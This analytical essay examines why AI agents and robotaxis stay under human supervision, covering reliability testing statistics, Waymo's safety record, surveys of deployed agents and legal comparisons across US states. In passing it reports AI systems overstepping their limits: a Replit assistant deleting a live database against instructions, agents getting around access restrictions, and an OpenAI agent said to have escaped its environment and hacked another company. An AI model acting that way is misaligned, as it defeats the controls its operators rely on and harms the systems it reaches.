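Breaking a task into very small steps and correcting errors as they arise can make very long tasks feasible. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this method to complete a task that would almost certainly fail at 99% accuracy per step. But the method requires errors to be at least partly random. *LEAD* (2026) found that when a model is consistently wrong on a single step, the whole task almost always fails, even if the model attempts the step several times and takes a majority vote. Repetition doesn't help because the model lacks the capability to do that step.

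Results on whole tasks also suggest that compounding per-step success rates underestimates how often agents complete long tasks. If GPT-5 had a constant chance of failing per minute of human work, it would succeed on about 6% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon. METR's fitted curve implies about 25%, probably because tasks differ in difficulty as well as length, and perhaps also because the model repairs some errors. Measuring success on whole tasks, where possible, is better than calculating it from single steps.

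### Being reliable and proving it

An agent can be reliable enough to run unchecked and still have a clerk looking over its work, because nobody has shown that it is reliable enough. If its true failure rate is *q*, it completes *n* runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *q*, a tester needs enough clean runs to bring this probability down to 5%:

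$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *q*) is about −*q* when *q* is small. The payment agent, which may fail at most once in a thousand, needs about 3,000 clean runs, while the coding agent, which may fail one time in five, needs 14.

An agent that fails during the test may still be reliable enough, but the tester needs more runs to show it, about 4,700 in total if there is one failure. Requiring a test with no failures would reject many good agents. An agent that fails once in 2,000 payments fails half as often as the limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 payments without a failure.

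An agent needs improvement if it isn't reliable enough, but if it only lacks proof of its reliability, supervised use can supply the extra runs it needs. Having a clerk check 3,000 payments costs the shop $15,000 and provides the evidence, as long as she catches and records every error. That evidence covers only the kinds of payment she saw, and strictly speaking the count starts again with each new version of the agent.

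### Waymo's 271 million miles

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of this problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Human driving in the US led to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles.

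The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars' true death rate were 20% below the human one, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than the human one. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the cars safe by test-driving alone before releasing them to the public.

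Google's project became Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, almost the RAND figure. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) mentions a fatal crash during those miles, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. The RAND calculation counts deaths regardless of fault, so even one raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to compare death rates.

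The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row represents about three crashes, where the human rate would have led to 58.

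These figures are Waymo's own, but IIHS independently reached a similar result. Over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, it found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, compared with 82% fewer in Waymo's larger dataset. Crashes serious enough for a typical driver to report to the police were 68% less frequent, at 1.28 per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Understanding AI reviewed 78 of Waymo's more serious recent crashes and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them.

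It is less clear how much old miles show about today's cars, because Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, as Bryan Reimer of MIT points out in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, which reduces this problem. A bigger gap is that the comparison leaves out freeways. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone, though nobody was hurt. Waymo's good record on city streets had not shown that its cars could handle freeway roadworks.

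The same arithmetic applies to software agents, and a large shop could test one on 3,000 refunds in a few days. But Waymo can compare its record with human crash statistics, whereas few shops know how often their clerks get a refund wrong. Refunds also vary, so a clean record on small ones is weak evidence about large ones.

### Rare catastrophic failures

The break-even formula uses the average cost of a failure, which can hide the danger of rare, very large losses. Suppose one agent makes a $100 mistake on one task in a hundred, and another makes a $1 million mistake on one task in a million. Both lose $1 per task on average, so by the formula both could run unchecked if a check cost $5. The first agent's losses are predictable, but a single failure by the second could bankrupt a small company. Testing would probably not reveal this risk, since the second agent has a 99.7% chance of completing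 3,000 runs without a failure.

Such failures do happen. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

Copies of an agent can also fail together. According to Understanding AI, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Apollo Go suddenly stopped across Wuhan in April 2026, some of them on freeways, apparently causing several crashes. A company that uses one model for all its payments runs a similar risk, because the model could repeat the same error in thousands of payments before anyone notices. Treating each failure as independent would make failures on this scale look practically impossible.

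Safety-critical industries therefore limit how often the worst failures may happen, regardless of the average harm. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for industrial safety systems also caps the probability of a dangerous failure.

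Testing alone cannot prove that an aircraft meets the aviation target. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers have to argue from the design instead. If a disaster requires two independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, it should happen about once in 10 billion hours. Showing that each part is that reliable would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which is feasible.

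This argument is hard to apply to AI agents because it depends on errors being independent. A second copy of the same model may make the same mistake as the one it is checking, just as majority voting failed in *LEAD* when the model was consistently wrong.

Strict limits also do harm when the human alternative is worse. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Reimer thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" than people to expand. The RAND argument is persuasive for ordinary crashes, which happen one at a time and are also caused by human drivers. It is weaker for a failure that could stop a whole fleet at once, because human drivers have no equivalent.

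For a payment agent, the simplest protection is a limit that the agent cannot override. If the payment system rejects any transfer above $200 and stops after $5,000 in a day, the shop can lose at most $5,000 a day in transfers. If checking a payment costs $5 and a bad payment loses at most $200, the required reliability is no higher than 97.5%, and about 120 clean runs would be enough to demonstrate it.

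## Reading surveys and usage records from deployed agents

To find out why a company still has a clerk approve everything its agent does, a researcher needs more than test results alone. The researcher can survey the people who run the agent or look at records of how much they let it do. Survey respondents can give only the reasons they know about and are willing to share. Usage records show how much autonomy people actually grant, without showing what keeps them from granting more.

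### What engineers report

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They focused on the 86 surveyed systems that were in production or pilot use. Every question was optional, so most results come from far fewer than 86 answers.

Of the sixty respondents who reported how many steps their agent can take before it needs user input, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said four or fewer. The team concludes that companies deliberately limit autonomy, and the interviews support this. But the step count is a loose measure of oversight because the user may not be an employee. For 40% of the systems, the users were mainly customers outside the company. A refund agent that can finish its whole job in four steps would count among the most restricted agents even if no employee ever saw its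 work.

The survey also asked what determines the number of steps. The options were the complexity of the problem, unpredictability in the agent's planning, a preset limit, and "I do not know". An engineer whose agent stops because a statute requires a signature could not report this, except perhaps by choosing "preset limit".

In the best-known ranking, 38% of respondents put core technical performance first, 17% put compliance and user trust first, and 3% put transparency and governance first. Only 29 people answered, so these percentages represent eleven, five and one respondents. If people were equally likely to put technical performance or compliance first, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in five.

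The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its numbers. Pan and colleagues describe the answers as the top challenges, but they asked people to sort the categories by importance for development and deployment. A bank's engineers might consider compliance vital even though they dealt with it long ago. The categories also overlap. Core technical performance includes speed, scale and computing costs as well as reliability, while governance includes liability for an agent's decisions. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that reliability holds agents back more than law does.

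The interviews are better evidence. Seven teams could not test their agents thoroughly and relied on expert review while they built their own test sets, so for some of them the main problem may have been proving reliability rather than achieving it. Five teams found that correctness fell as tasks became more complex. Five teams, including some of the same ones, said that old systems and existing security and compliance requirements restricted what the agent could do. Pan and colleagues class all three as reliability problems, although some of the compliance requirements may well come from the law.

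### How teams deploy agents they don't fully trust

These teams deployed their agents anyway, mostly by limiting the damage a mistake could do. Six of the 20 gave the agent read-only access. One such agent diagnoses faults in a company's online services and proposes a repair, which an engineer carries out. Three teams used a sandbox, a copy of the real system where mistakes do no harm. One code-migration agent rewrites and tests programs in the sandbox, and its changes reach the real system only after they pass automatic checks. Another team gave its agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but found that agents can sometimes get around those restrictions.

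Sixteen of the 20 teams also fixed the workflow in advance. For example, an insurance AI agent always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It chooses how to do each step but can't skip or add steps. And 52% of the surveyed systems mainly serve the company's own employees, who are well placed to notice errors.

Read-only access and sandboxes make failures less harmful, and fixed workflows probably make them rarer. Teams would have little reason to take these precautions if their agents rarely made mistakes, so the precautions are stronger evidence of a reliability limit than the ranking is. They aren't conclusive, since a company might also make an agent read-only because a rule restricts who may change a record. The precautions also mean that a "deployed" agent may do only part of a job. The fault-finding agent, for example, can run unchecked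 while diagnosing a fault, but not when the fault has to be fixed.

Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reports similar caution in a survey of 500 large companies by the IT company Infosys and HfS Research. Almost 60% said their most advanced agents do simple, rules-based tasks, and only 12% were comfortable giving agents broad access to sensitive data. Infosys and HfS concluded that "containment, not capability, is the current ceiling". This makes capability a less likely explanation, but a company might contain an agent because it makes mistakes, hackers could hijack it, or data protection law makes leaks expensive.

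### How much autonomy users grant

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and its API, which customers use to build their own agents on Anthropic's models.

Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

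Experienced users also gave the agent more freedom. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that people come to trust the agent and switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

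That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some users may have found the setting that turns this off. Others may be tired of clicking "OK", a problem the software developer Simon Willison calls confirmation fatigue. Heavy users may also have been more trusting from the start. Everyone in the analysis had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February had averaged about five a day. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how many of them changed.

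In the API records, only 0.8% of actions were irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). This is a share of individual actions, so it can be low even if people often let agents make decisions they can't undo. If an agent edits files 199 times and then emails the result to a customer, only 0.5% of its actions are irreversible, even though every job includes one.

Using Claude to classify API actions, Anthropic also found that 73% appeared to have a human involved. The true figure could be lower, because spot checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. It could also be higher, because Claude had no access to any review that took place later in a customer's own systems.

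### Testing the case for an overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than users give them, a gap it calls a deployment overhang. Its evidence is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If better models were the only reason for longer turns, the longest turns should have jumped with each release.

Smooth growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because users don't all switch to a new model on the day it comes out, and those who do need time to discover what it can handle. Several releases adopted gradually could produce a smooth curve even if every increase ultimately came from a better model. An overhang would still exist in that case, but only until users caught up.

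Turn length is also an imperfect measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. A faster model finishes the same work in less time, while getting stuck makes a turn longer. In a sample of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. The 45-minute turns support the case for an overhang only if they produced good work, which turn length alone doesn't establish.

The length that one turn in a thousand exceeds also depends on the mix of users. Suppose one in 500 of hobbyists' turns lasts over 45 minutes, but only one in 5,000 of office workers' turns does. If each group accounts for half of all turns, 0.11% of turns last over 45 minutes, so the one-in-a-thousand length is slightly above 45 minutes. If the hobbyists' share falls to a quarter, only 0.065% of turns last that long and the figure drops below 45 minutes, although nobody has changed how they use the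 agent.

The longest turns became shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled by mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the newcomers changed the mix of users and that people went back from hobby projects to more tightly defined work after the holidays. The decline supports Anthropic's claim that capability alone doesn't determine turn length, since the models had presumably not got worse. But if a change in users or projects can explain the fall, it might also explain part of the earlier rise, which would then be weaker evidence of growing trust.

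Anthropic's second piece of evidence comes from its own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while they went from intervening 5.4 times per session to 3.3. A simpler explanation, that people intervened less because the agent had improved, fits these figures at least as well.

Anthropic also mentions METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, far longer than even the longest turns. But it warns that the two are not directly comparable, because the horizon is based on how long tasks take humans. Even a comparable figure would be poor evidence of an overhang, because a programmer may be right to check an agent that fails half the time.

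The records are therefore good evidence that capability is not the only limit on autonomy, but they don't show whether users could safely check less. If the required reliability is higher than what the agent achieves, the apparent overhang is a reliability limit. Anthropic could test this by turning approvals off by default for a random half of new users, in a sandbox and with the same model for everyone. The approvals would be unnecessary if both groups did equally good work, and worth having if the group without them ended up with more broken code.

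Neither source provides much evidence about legal limits. Nearly half of the API actions were in software engineering, where laws rarely require a person to approve each edit. If a law keeps agents out of an occupation altogether, they leave no usage records there.

### VentureBeat's fall from 75% to 56%

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat of companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of the companies surveyed either let agents make some changes to live software without human review or were building systems to allow it within a year. In August, that share fell to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

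The 19-point drop could reflect a difference in who answered, because neither sample was random. Each wave consisted of different VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at companies with autonomous agents. If the July sample was about as large, a drop of this size would be unlikely to arise by chance between two random samples.

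The change in how many respondents had the final say over AI purchases does not explain the drop between the waves. Their share of the sample rose from 44% to 53%, and they were more permissive than the rest in both months, so the change should have raised the overall figure. Among these respondents, the figure fell even further, from 88% to 61%. A different mix of industries or company sizes could still explain the overall drop.

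The earlier surveys give more reason for caution. In June the figure was 66%, according to VentureBeat, so the series went up nine points and then down nineteen within two months. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of companies that fully trust automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, while the rate at which agents passed those tests and then failed customers stayed the same. Companies rarely change their policies that quickly, so at least part of the swings seems more likely to come from surveying different respondents.

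The headline figure also combines companies that already allow some unreviewed changes with those that only plan to. In June, 34% already allowed them. In August, the share was 32% of companies with autonomous agents, or 27% of all respondents. Whichever August figure is the right comparison for June, the share planning to allow such changes fell more than the share already allowing them.

Of the August respondents whose companies test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent pass those tests and then fail a customer within the past year, which would be a good reason to keep a human reviewer. Business Standard also mentions an OpenAI agent that escaped its controlled environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, which could have alarmed people whose own agents had caused no problems. Plumb notes that the data do not establish why companies became more cautious. The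 survey is modest evidence that enthusiasm for unreviewed changes cooled over the summer, but it provides almost no evidence that reliability rather than law was the reason.

### Official statistics on legal uncertainty

Government surveys have much better samples, and some include direct questions about law. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asks companies with at least ten employees why they do not use AI. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, gives the results for 2025. The most common reason was a lack of expertise, at 70%, followed by unclear legal consequences at 54% and data protection concerns at 53%. Only 18% said AI would not be useful.

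In Europe, 11% of companies had considered AI but weren't using it. Roughly half of these cited legal uncertainty as a reason, or about 6% of all companies. Among companies with over 250 employees, the share is 8%, according to Euronews (2026). About 20% of companies already used AI, and the remaining 69% or so had never considered it and gave no reason.

The answer option also covers only uncertainty about legal consequences, so it doesn't describe a company that knows the law forbids its plan. The survey includes AI of every kind, from text analysis upwards, so a company could tick the box because it worries about copyright in a chatbot's output. It also leaves out the financial sector, where licensing rules may matter a good deal.

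Legal uncertainty doesn't necessarily stop businesses from using AI, either. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), only 53% of businesses already using AI were aware of regulatory guidance on it, and 19% found it clear. Testing whether unclear law deters adoption would require comparing how often similar users and non-users complain about it, but Eurostat asks its question only of non-users.

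British figures can be misread in a different way. In the first wave of the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, the most common reasons for not adopting AI were that businesses saw no need for it or lacked the skills. Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026), a summary of the results, puts these at 71% and 60%. It also gives 72% for unclear regulation, but that is the share of businesses already naming it as a barrier who called it a significant one, so regulation may be a serious problem for a small group.

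The main advantage of such surveys is that their results are stable enough to track. Eurostat's figure for legal uncertainty moved by about one percentage point between 2024 and 2025, whereas VentureBeat's headline figure moved by 19 percentage points in a month. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) describes the second British wave, which included 3,503 telephone interviews with a representative sample of businesses and 50 longer interviews to explore their answers.

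Most official surveys lack a question about autonomy. A Eurobarometer survey for the European Commission comes closer. It found that 42% of small and medium-sized companies use AI or software to help manage staff and work, but only 2% fully automate decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The main obstacles to wider use were high costs and a shortage of skills, but these may not be the reasons companies keep a manager in charge of the tools.

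### Who is missing, and what "reliability" means

Surveys of deployed agents leave out projects that were never deployed. Suppose that companies propose 100 agents and lawyers stop 40 before anyone builds them. Of the 60 that go into use, a clerk checks 45 because they make mistakes and 5 because the law requires it, and the other 10 run unchecked. In a survey of the 60, reliability would account for 90% of the checking. Across all 100 proposals, law and reliability each limit 45.

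Capability failures drop out of the sample in the same way, because a company abandons an agent that can't do the job. Unreliable agents are more likely to stay in it, because a team can still deploy them by adding a clerk or a sandbox. Surveys like that of Pan and colleagues will therefore tend to overstate reliability as a limit relative to capability and law, though by an unknown amount. Pan and colleagues did allow respondents to describe cancelled systems and asked interviewees about abandoned prototypes, so a similar survey could focus on these cases.

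The respondent's job also affects the answer. Pan and colleagues mostly heard from software and machine learning engineers, who work on technical problems and may never see a proposal that the legal department rejected. *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*, from the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, covers legal and compliance work, where the forum consistently heard about uncertain duties and liability as well as inaccurate models.

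The two professions may also be describing the same obstacle. The earlier refund agent needs a 95% success rate to run unchecked, or 97.5% once the shop counts the penalties for wrong refunds. If the agent succeeds 96% of the time, it meets the first threshold but not the second. An engineer would say it isn't reliable enough, and a lawyer would say the liability is too high. Both are right, because either a better agent or a lower penalty would let the shop stop checking.

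Survey answers are harder to interpret when they rely on a vague word like "trust". Fortune (2025) reports that only 6% of more than 600 technology leaders surveyed by the software company Workato and Harvard Business Review fully trusted agents to handle essential business processes from start to finish. A manager might distrust an agent because it makes mistakes, because it could leak data, or because the manager would get the blame.

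### Better questions

A more useful survey would ask about one task at a time and about what would change the company's mind. For each task that a person still checks, the researcher could ask whether the company would let the agent run unchecked:

- if it never made a mistake, with the law as it is
- if no law required a person and nobody could sue or fine the company over the agent's mistakes, with the agent as it is
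- if both were true

| Flawless agent | No legal obstacle | Both | Likely limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | Capability or reliability |
| no | yes | yes | A legal constraint |
| yes | yes | yes | Liability |
| no | no | yes | A legal constraint, together with capability or reliability |
| no | no | no | Something else, such as cost or customers' preferences |

Repeated test runs would separate capability problems from reliability problems. Asking an engineer and a lawyer separately about the same agent would show how much the answer depends on who is asked. Anyone who blames the law should have to name the rule, and anyone who blames reliability should give the measured error rate and the rate the company would accept.

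Researchers could find the missing projects by starting from a company's list of proposals instead of its list of running agents, and asking who stopped each proposal that did not go ahead and at what stage. Repeated surveys should return to the same companies and report what those companies allow now separately from what they plan.

Even careful answers to "what if" questions are only predictions. A manager who says a rule is the only obstacle may find another once the rule is gone. Researchers should record the answers and, after a rule or a model changes, check whether the company did what it said it would.

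## Comparing places with different laws

When a manager says the company has a clerk check its refund agent only because the law requires it, the manager is predicting what the company would do without that law. If the company runs the same agent in a country with no such law, a researcher can see whether a clerk still checks it there. Self-driving vehicles offer the most comparisons of this kind because each US state sets its own rules for them.

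### How the comparison works

The researcher picks one company and one system, then checks whether the law in each place allows the system to run without a person and whether the system does run without one there.

| | It runs without a person | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **The law allows it** | Nothing to explain | Law is not the sole limit |
| **The law forbids it** | The rule has a gap, or nobody enforces it | Law may be the limit |

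The top right box is the most informative. There, the law permits the system to run unchecked but it still doesn't, so either the agent isn't capable or reliable enough, or something other than capability, reliability or law is holding it back.

The bottom right box shows very little by itself. A ban on driverless taxis in 1990 would have belonged there, even though no car could have driven itself at the time. To conclude that the law is what prevents deployment, the researcher also needs a similar place where the law allows the agent and it is in use. Its use there shows that it is good enough for that place, and probably for the place with the ban too if the two are alike.

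A comparison of places with different laws must use the same level of human supervision in each place. Many places let a company test a self-driving car with a person at the wheel but not without one, so "self-driving cars are legal here" could mean legal only with a person at the wheel or legal without one.

### New York and Massachusetts

By June 2026 Waymo was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week in ten US cities, but none in New York, the country's largest ride-hailing market. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) attributes its absence there to politics rather than technology. The city gave Waymo a six-month testing permit in 2025. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed legalising commercial pilots everywhere in the state except New York City, but she withdrew the proposal a month later. Waymo's permission to test in the city lapsed in March.

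Waymo's safety record probably doesn't explain its absence from New York. A Hunter College team claimed that Waymo's cars were less safe than the city's for-hire vehicles, but retracted the claim and then found that Waymo's cars had 62% fewer injury crashes (Nessen, 2026, *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*).

Tesla provides a second comparison. In early September 2026 it launched the Cybercab, a taxi with no steering wheel, in six cities in Texas and Florida (Khalifeh 2026, *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*). The Cybercabs seen in New York had a steering wheel and a person behind it. The city's transportation department said that Tesla was testing a "supervised" system, which needs no permit, whereas an autonomous one would need city and state approval (Khalifeh's *Are Tesla's Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*). This is weaker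 evidence than Waymo's absence, because Tesla had only just started running Cybercabs without controls and might have wanted a driver in New York regardless of the law.

Waymo's lobbying also suggests that the law is what limits its deployment. *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars* (Jefferson, 2026) reports that a group backed by the company began campaigning in September to open New York State to self-driving cars. Waymo would gain little from this if it couldn't serve the market. The published spending total would be a misleading estimate of the rule's shadow price, because most of the money went to a different issue. *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year*, also by Jefferson, covers the first half of 2026, and $12.7 million of that spending came from an Uber-backed campaign about insurance.

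The Massachusetts governor's office planned to legalise driverless ride services through an economic development bill, the Mass Wins Act. It dropped the provision in spring 2026 after the state's economic development secretary met labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents over 70,000 gig workers (Wilkins (2026), *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, drawing on the *Boston Globe*). In the autumn, unions rallied against Waymo, and several groups warned a transportation committee about economic and safety risks (Petersen (2026), *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*).

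Bills on autonomous vehicles also failed in Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington and Illinois, according to Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*. Where a legislature has passed nothing, the older traffic laws still apply, and they may or may not require a human driver, so these states don't automatically belong in the bottom row. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are trying to write local rules for robotaxis that companies are already testing on their streets.

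A New Jersey bill would require autonomous vehicles to have cameras and at least two other kinds of sensor. If it passed, it would keep out Tesla's taxis, which rely on cameras alone, but not Waymo's, which also use radar and lidar (a laser-based sensor). The law would then limit deployment for one company but not the other in the same state.

### Whether opposition is the deeper limit

New York's rules have lasted because people defend them. Popa names Mayor Zohran Mamdani, the taxi lobby and the unions as the opponents of change. Mamdani says he will weigh taxi drivers' interests when he decides on rules for the technology (Sayers, 2026, *New York City Is Keeping Waymo Off Its Streets For Now*). Both the law and the organised opposition that preserves it therefore keep Waymo out.

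Waymo's options depend on why opponents object. If they mainly fear crashes, a longer safety record should eventually persuade some of them, and the underlying limit is reliability, or proof of it. If they mainly fear for drivers' jobs, a better car makes the threat worse. Bill Davis, the president of a Teamsters local, objected to a bill in Washington, D.C., on both grounds. Mamdani's position and the events in Massachusetts suggest that jobs matter more, at least to the politicians.

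Opposition also comes from outside the unions. Uber wants laws that require networks to mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would stop Waymo getting too far ahead. Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which seven in ten US adults were not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, with riding in a driverless car. Some legislators who seem to be giving in to a union may therefore be agreeing with their voters.

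One test of whether a law is a real obstacle, or just a sign of opposition, is whether the opposition still blocks deployment after the law changes. In August 2026 California issued its first permits to test autonomous trucks, to Aurora and Kodiak, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed (Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The trucks went onto the road despite the lawsuit, so the law had been a real obstacle. But a court could still strike down the rules that the permits depend on.

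As with California's AB 1609, the limit in New York and Massachusetts counts as law, though opposition is what keeps it in place.

The evidence is weaker for the seven states where bills failed. Axios credits unions with blocking legislation in many states, but bills fail for many reasons.

### Places where the law said yes and nothing came

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, allowed self-driving tests by executive order in 2015 and updated the order in March 2018 to cover cars with nobody inside. Waymo had been in the state since 2016. When it launched a taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018, it still put safety drivers in its cars, although no Arizona rule required them. It didn't open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

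Texas legalised driverless vehicles statewide from September 2017 and barred cities from adding their own rules. Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, began driverless rides in Austin more than five years later, and driverless trucks took longer still.

| | Law allowed it from | Service without a driver began | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis in Arizona | March 2018 | October 2020 | 2 years 7 months |
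| Taxis in Texas | September 2017 | December 2022 | 5 years 3 months |
| Trucks in Texas | September 2017 | May 2025 | 7 years 8 months |
| Taxis in Germany | July 2021 | Not by the end of 2025 | Over 4 years |

In the American cases, something other than law was the limit during the gap. The grid can't show whether that was capability or reliability, but Waymo's cars were completing trips around Phoenix with a safety driver watching, so they could do the task. Waymo lacked either enough reliability to remove the driver or enough evidence of that reliability.

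Germany is harder to interpret. Its 2021 law allows cars to drive themselves within approved areas, but the operator needs a permit for the vehicle, another for the area, and a human supervisor who can intervene remotely. Bosch and Mercedes-Benz used the law in 2022 to get approval for driverless parking in a garage at Stuttgart airport. Driverless taxis took longer, and at the end of 2025 Volkswagen's test vehicles in Hamburg still had safety drivers. By then Waymo was running without drivers in several American cities, so the technology existed, but German companies did not have it. The delay could be due to weaker local technology, Waymo's choice of markets or the permit requirements. Germany belongs somewhere between the two rows because its law allows driverless taxis, but on conditions that nobody has yet met.

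It also helps to compare companies under the same law. *Autonomous Vehicles Thrive in Arizona's Free-Market Fast Lane* (Norman, 2025) credits the state's success with autonomous vehicles to its light rules. Norman works for the Goldwater Institute, which campaigns for such rules. By March 2025, 13 companies had permission to test or operate in Arizona, but only Waymo ran a large driverless taxi service there. The same rules applied to all 13, so they can't explain why Waymo was ahead, though light rules may have been necessary for its service.

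### Aurora's observer

Aurora launched driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025, with a human observer in the back seat on some trips. Just over two weeks later, it moved the observer to the driver's seat. The truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, had asked for the change because the truck contained prototype parts, Aurora's chief executive said at the time (Urmson (2025), in *Updating Our Driverless Operations*). Urmson was confident that the truck didn't need the observer, who would not operate it, but agreed out of respect for a long-standing partner. Without this explanation, the change could have been mistaken for a response to a regulator or a near miss.

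PACCAR's request is hard to classify as a limit of capability, reliability or law, because the company may have doubted its own parts or worried about being blamed for a crash. Either way, Aurora could avoid the limit by using another manufacturer's trucks, and it did so on 22 July 2026. Its second-generation system runs on trucks from International Motors and needs no human in the cab, according to TTNews' *Aurora unveils its second-generation autonomous trucks* (2026). The following week, PACCAR's chief executive said that the company still did not plan to take drivers out of its own autonomous trucks (TTNews' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026)). Aurora's hardware had also improved, so the manufacturer was not the only change. But the contrast between the two makes of truck in the same month is good evidence that the need for PACCAR's consent had limited deployment.

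Aurora says weather constrained its driverless operations in Texas about 40% of the time in 2025 (Heavy Duty Trucking, *Aurora Adds 1,000-Mile Driverless Run from Fort Worth to Phoenix*, 2026). Customers had booked all of its capacity through the third quarter of 2026, so demand was not the limit. Federal law helps Aurora on long routes because it limits how many hours a human may drive without rest. The 1,000-mile run to Phoenix is longer than one driver can legally complete in a shift.

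By the end of July 2026 Aurora was operating 25 trucks, a handful of them the new model, and it expected a couple of hundred by the end of the year. It had counted nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight*. An observer sat in the driver's seat for much of that time, so a researcher filling in the grid shouldn't rely on the word "driverless".

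The same company faced a different limit in California, where it did not receive permission even to test its trucks until August 2026, 15 months after its Texas launch.

### Tesla in Texas

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a "safety monitor" in the front passenger seat. Texas didn't yet require a permit for driverless cars, and Waymo was already carrying passengers in the same city. This suggests that Tesla used the monitor because its cars weren't reliable enough, or because it doubted that they were.

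Texas had allowed robotaxis since 2017, but a new law then added a requirement that companies get authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, which could also revoke it (Engadget's *Texas will require permits for self-driving cars starting in September* (2025)). Tesla received its authorisation, for 42 Model Y cars, in late May 2026. Miami Herald's *Tesla Just Got A Big Texas Advantage For Its Driverless Taxi Rollout* (2026) mistakenly presents this as Texas joining the states that allow robotaxis and replacing stricter rules. Anyone who took May 2026 as the date when Texas first allowed robotaxis would wrongly blame the law for Tesla's slow start.

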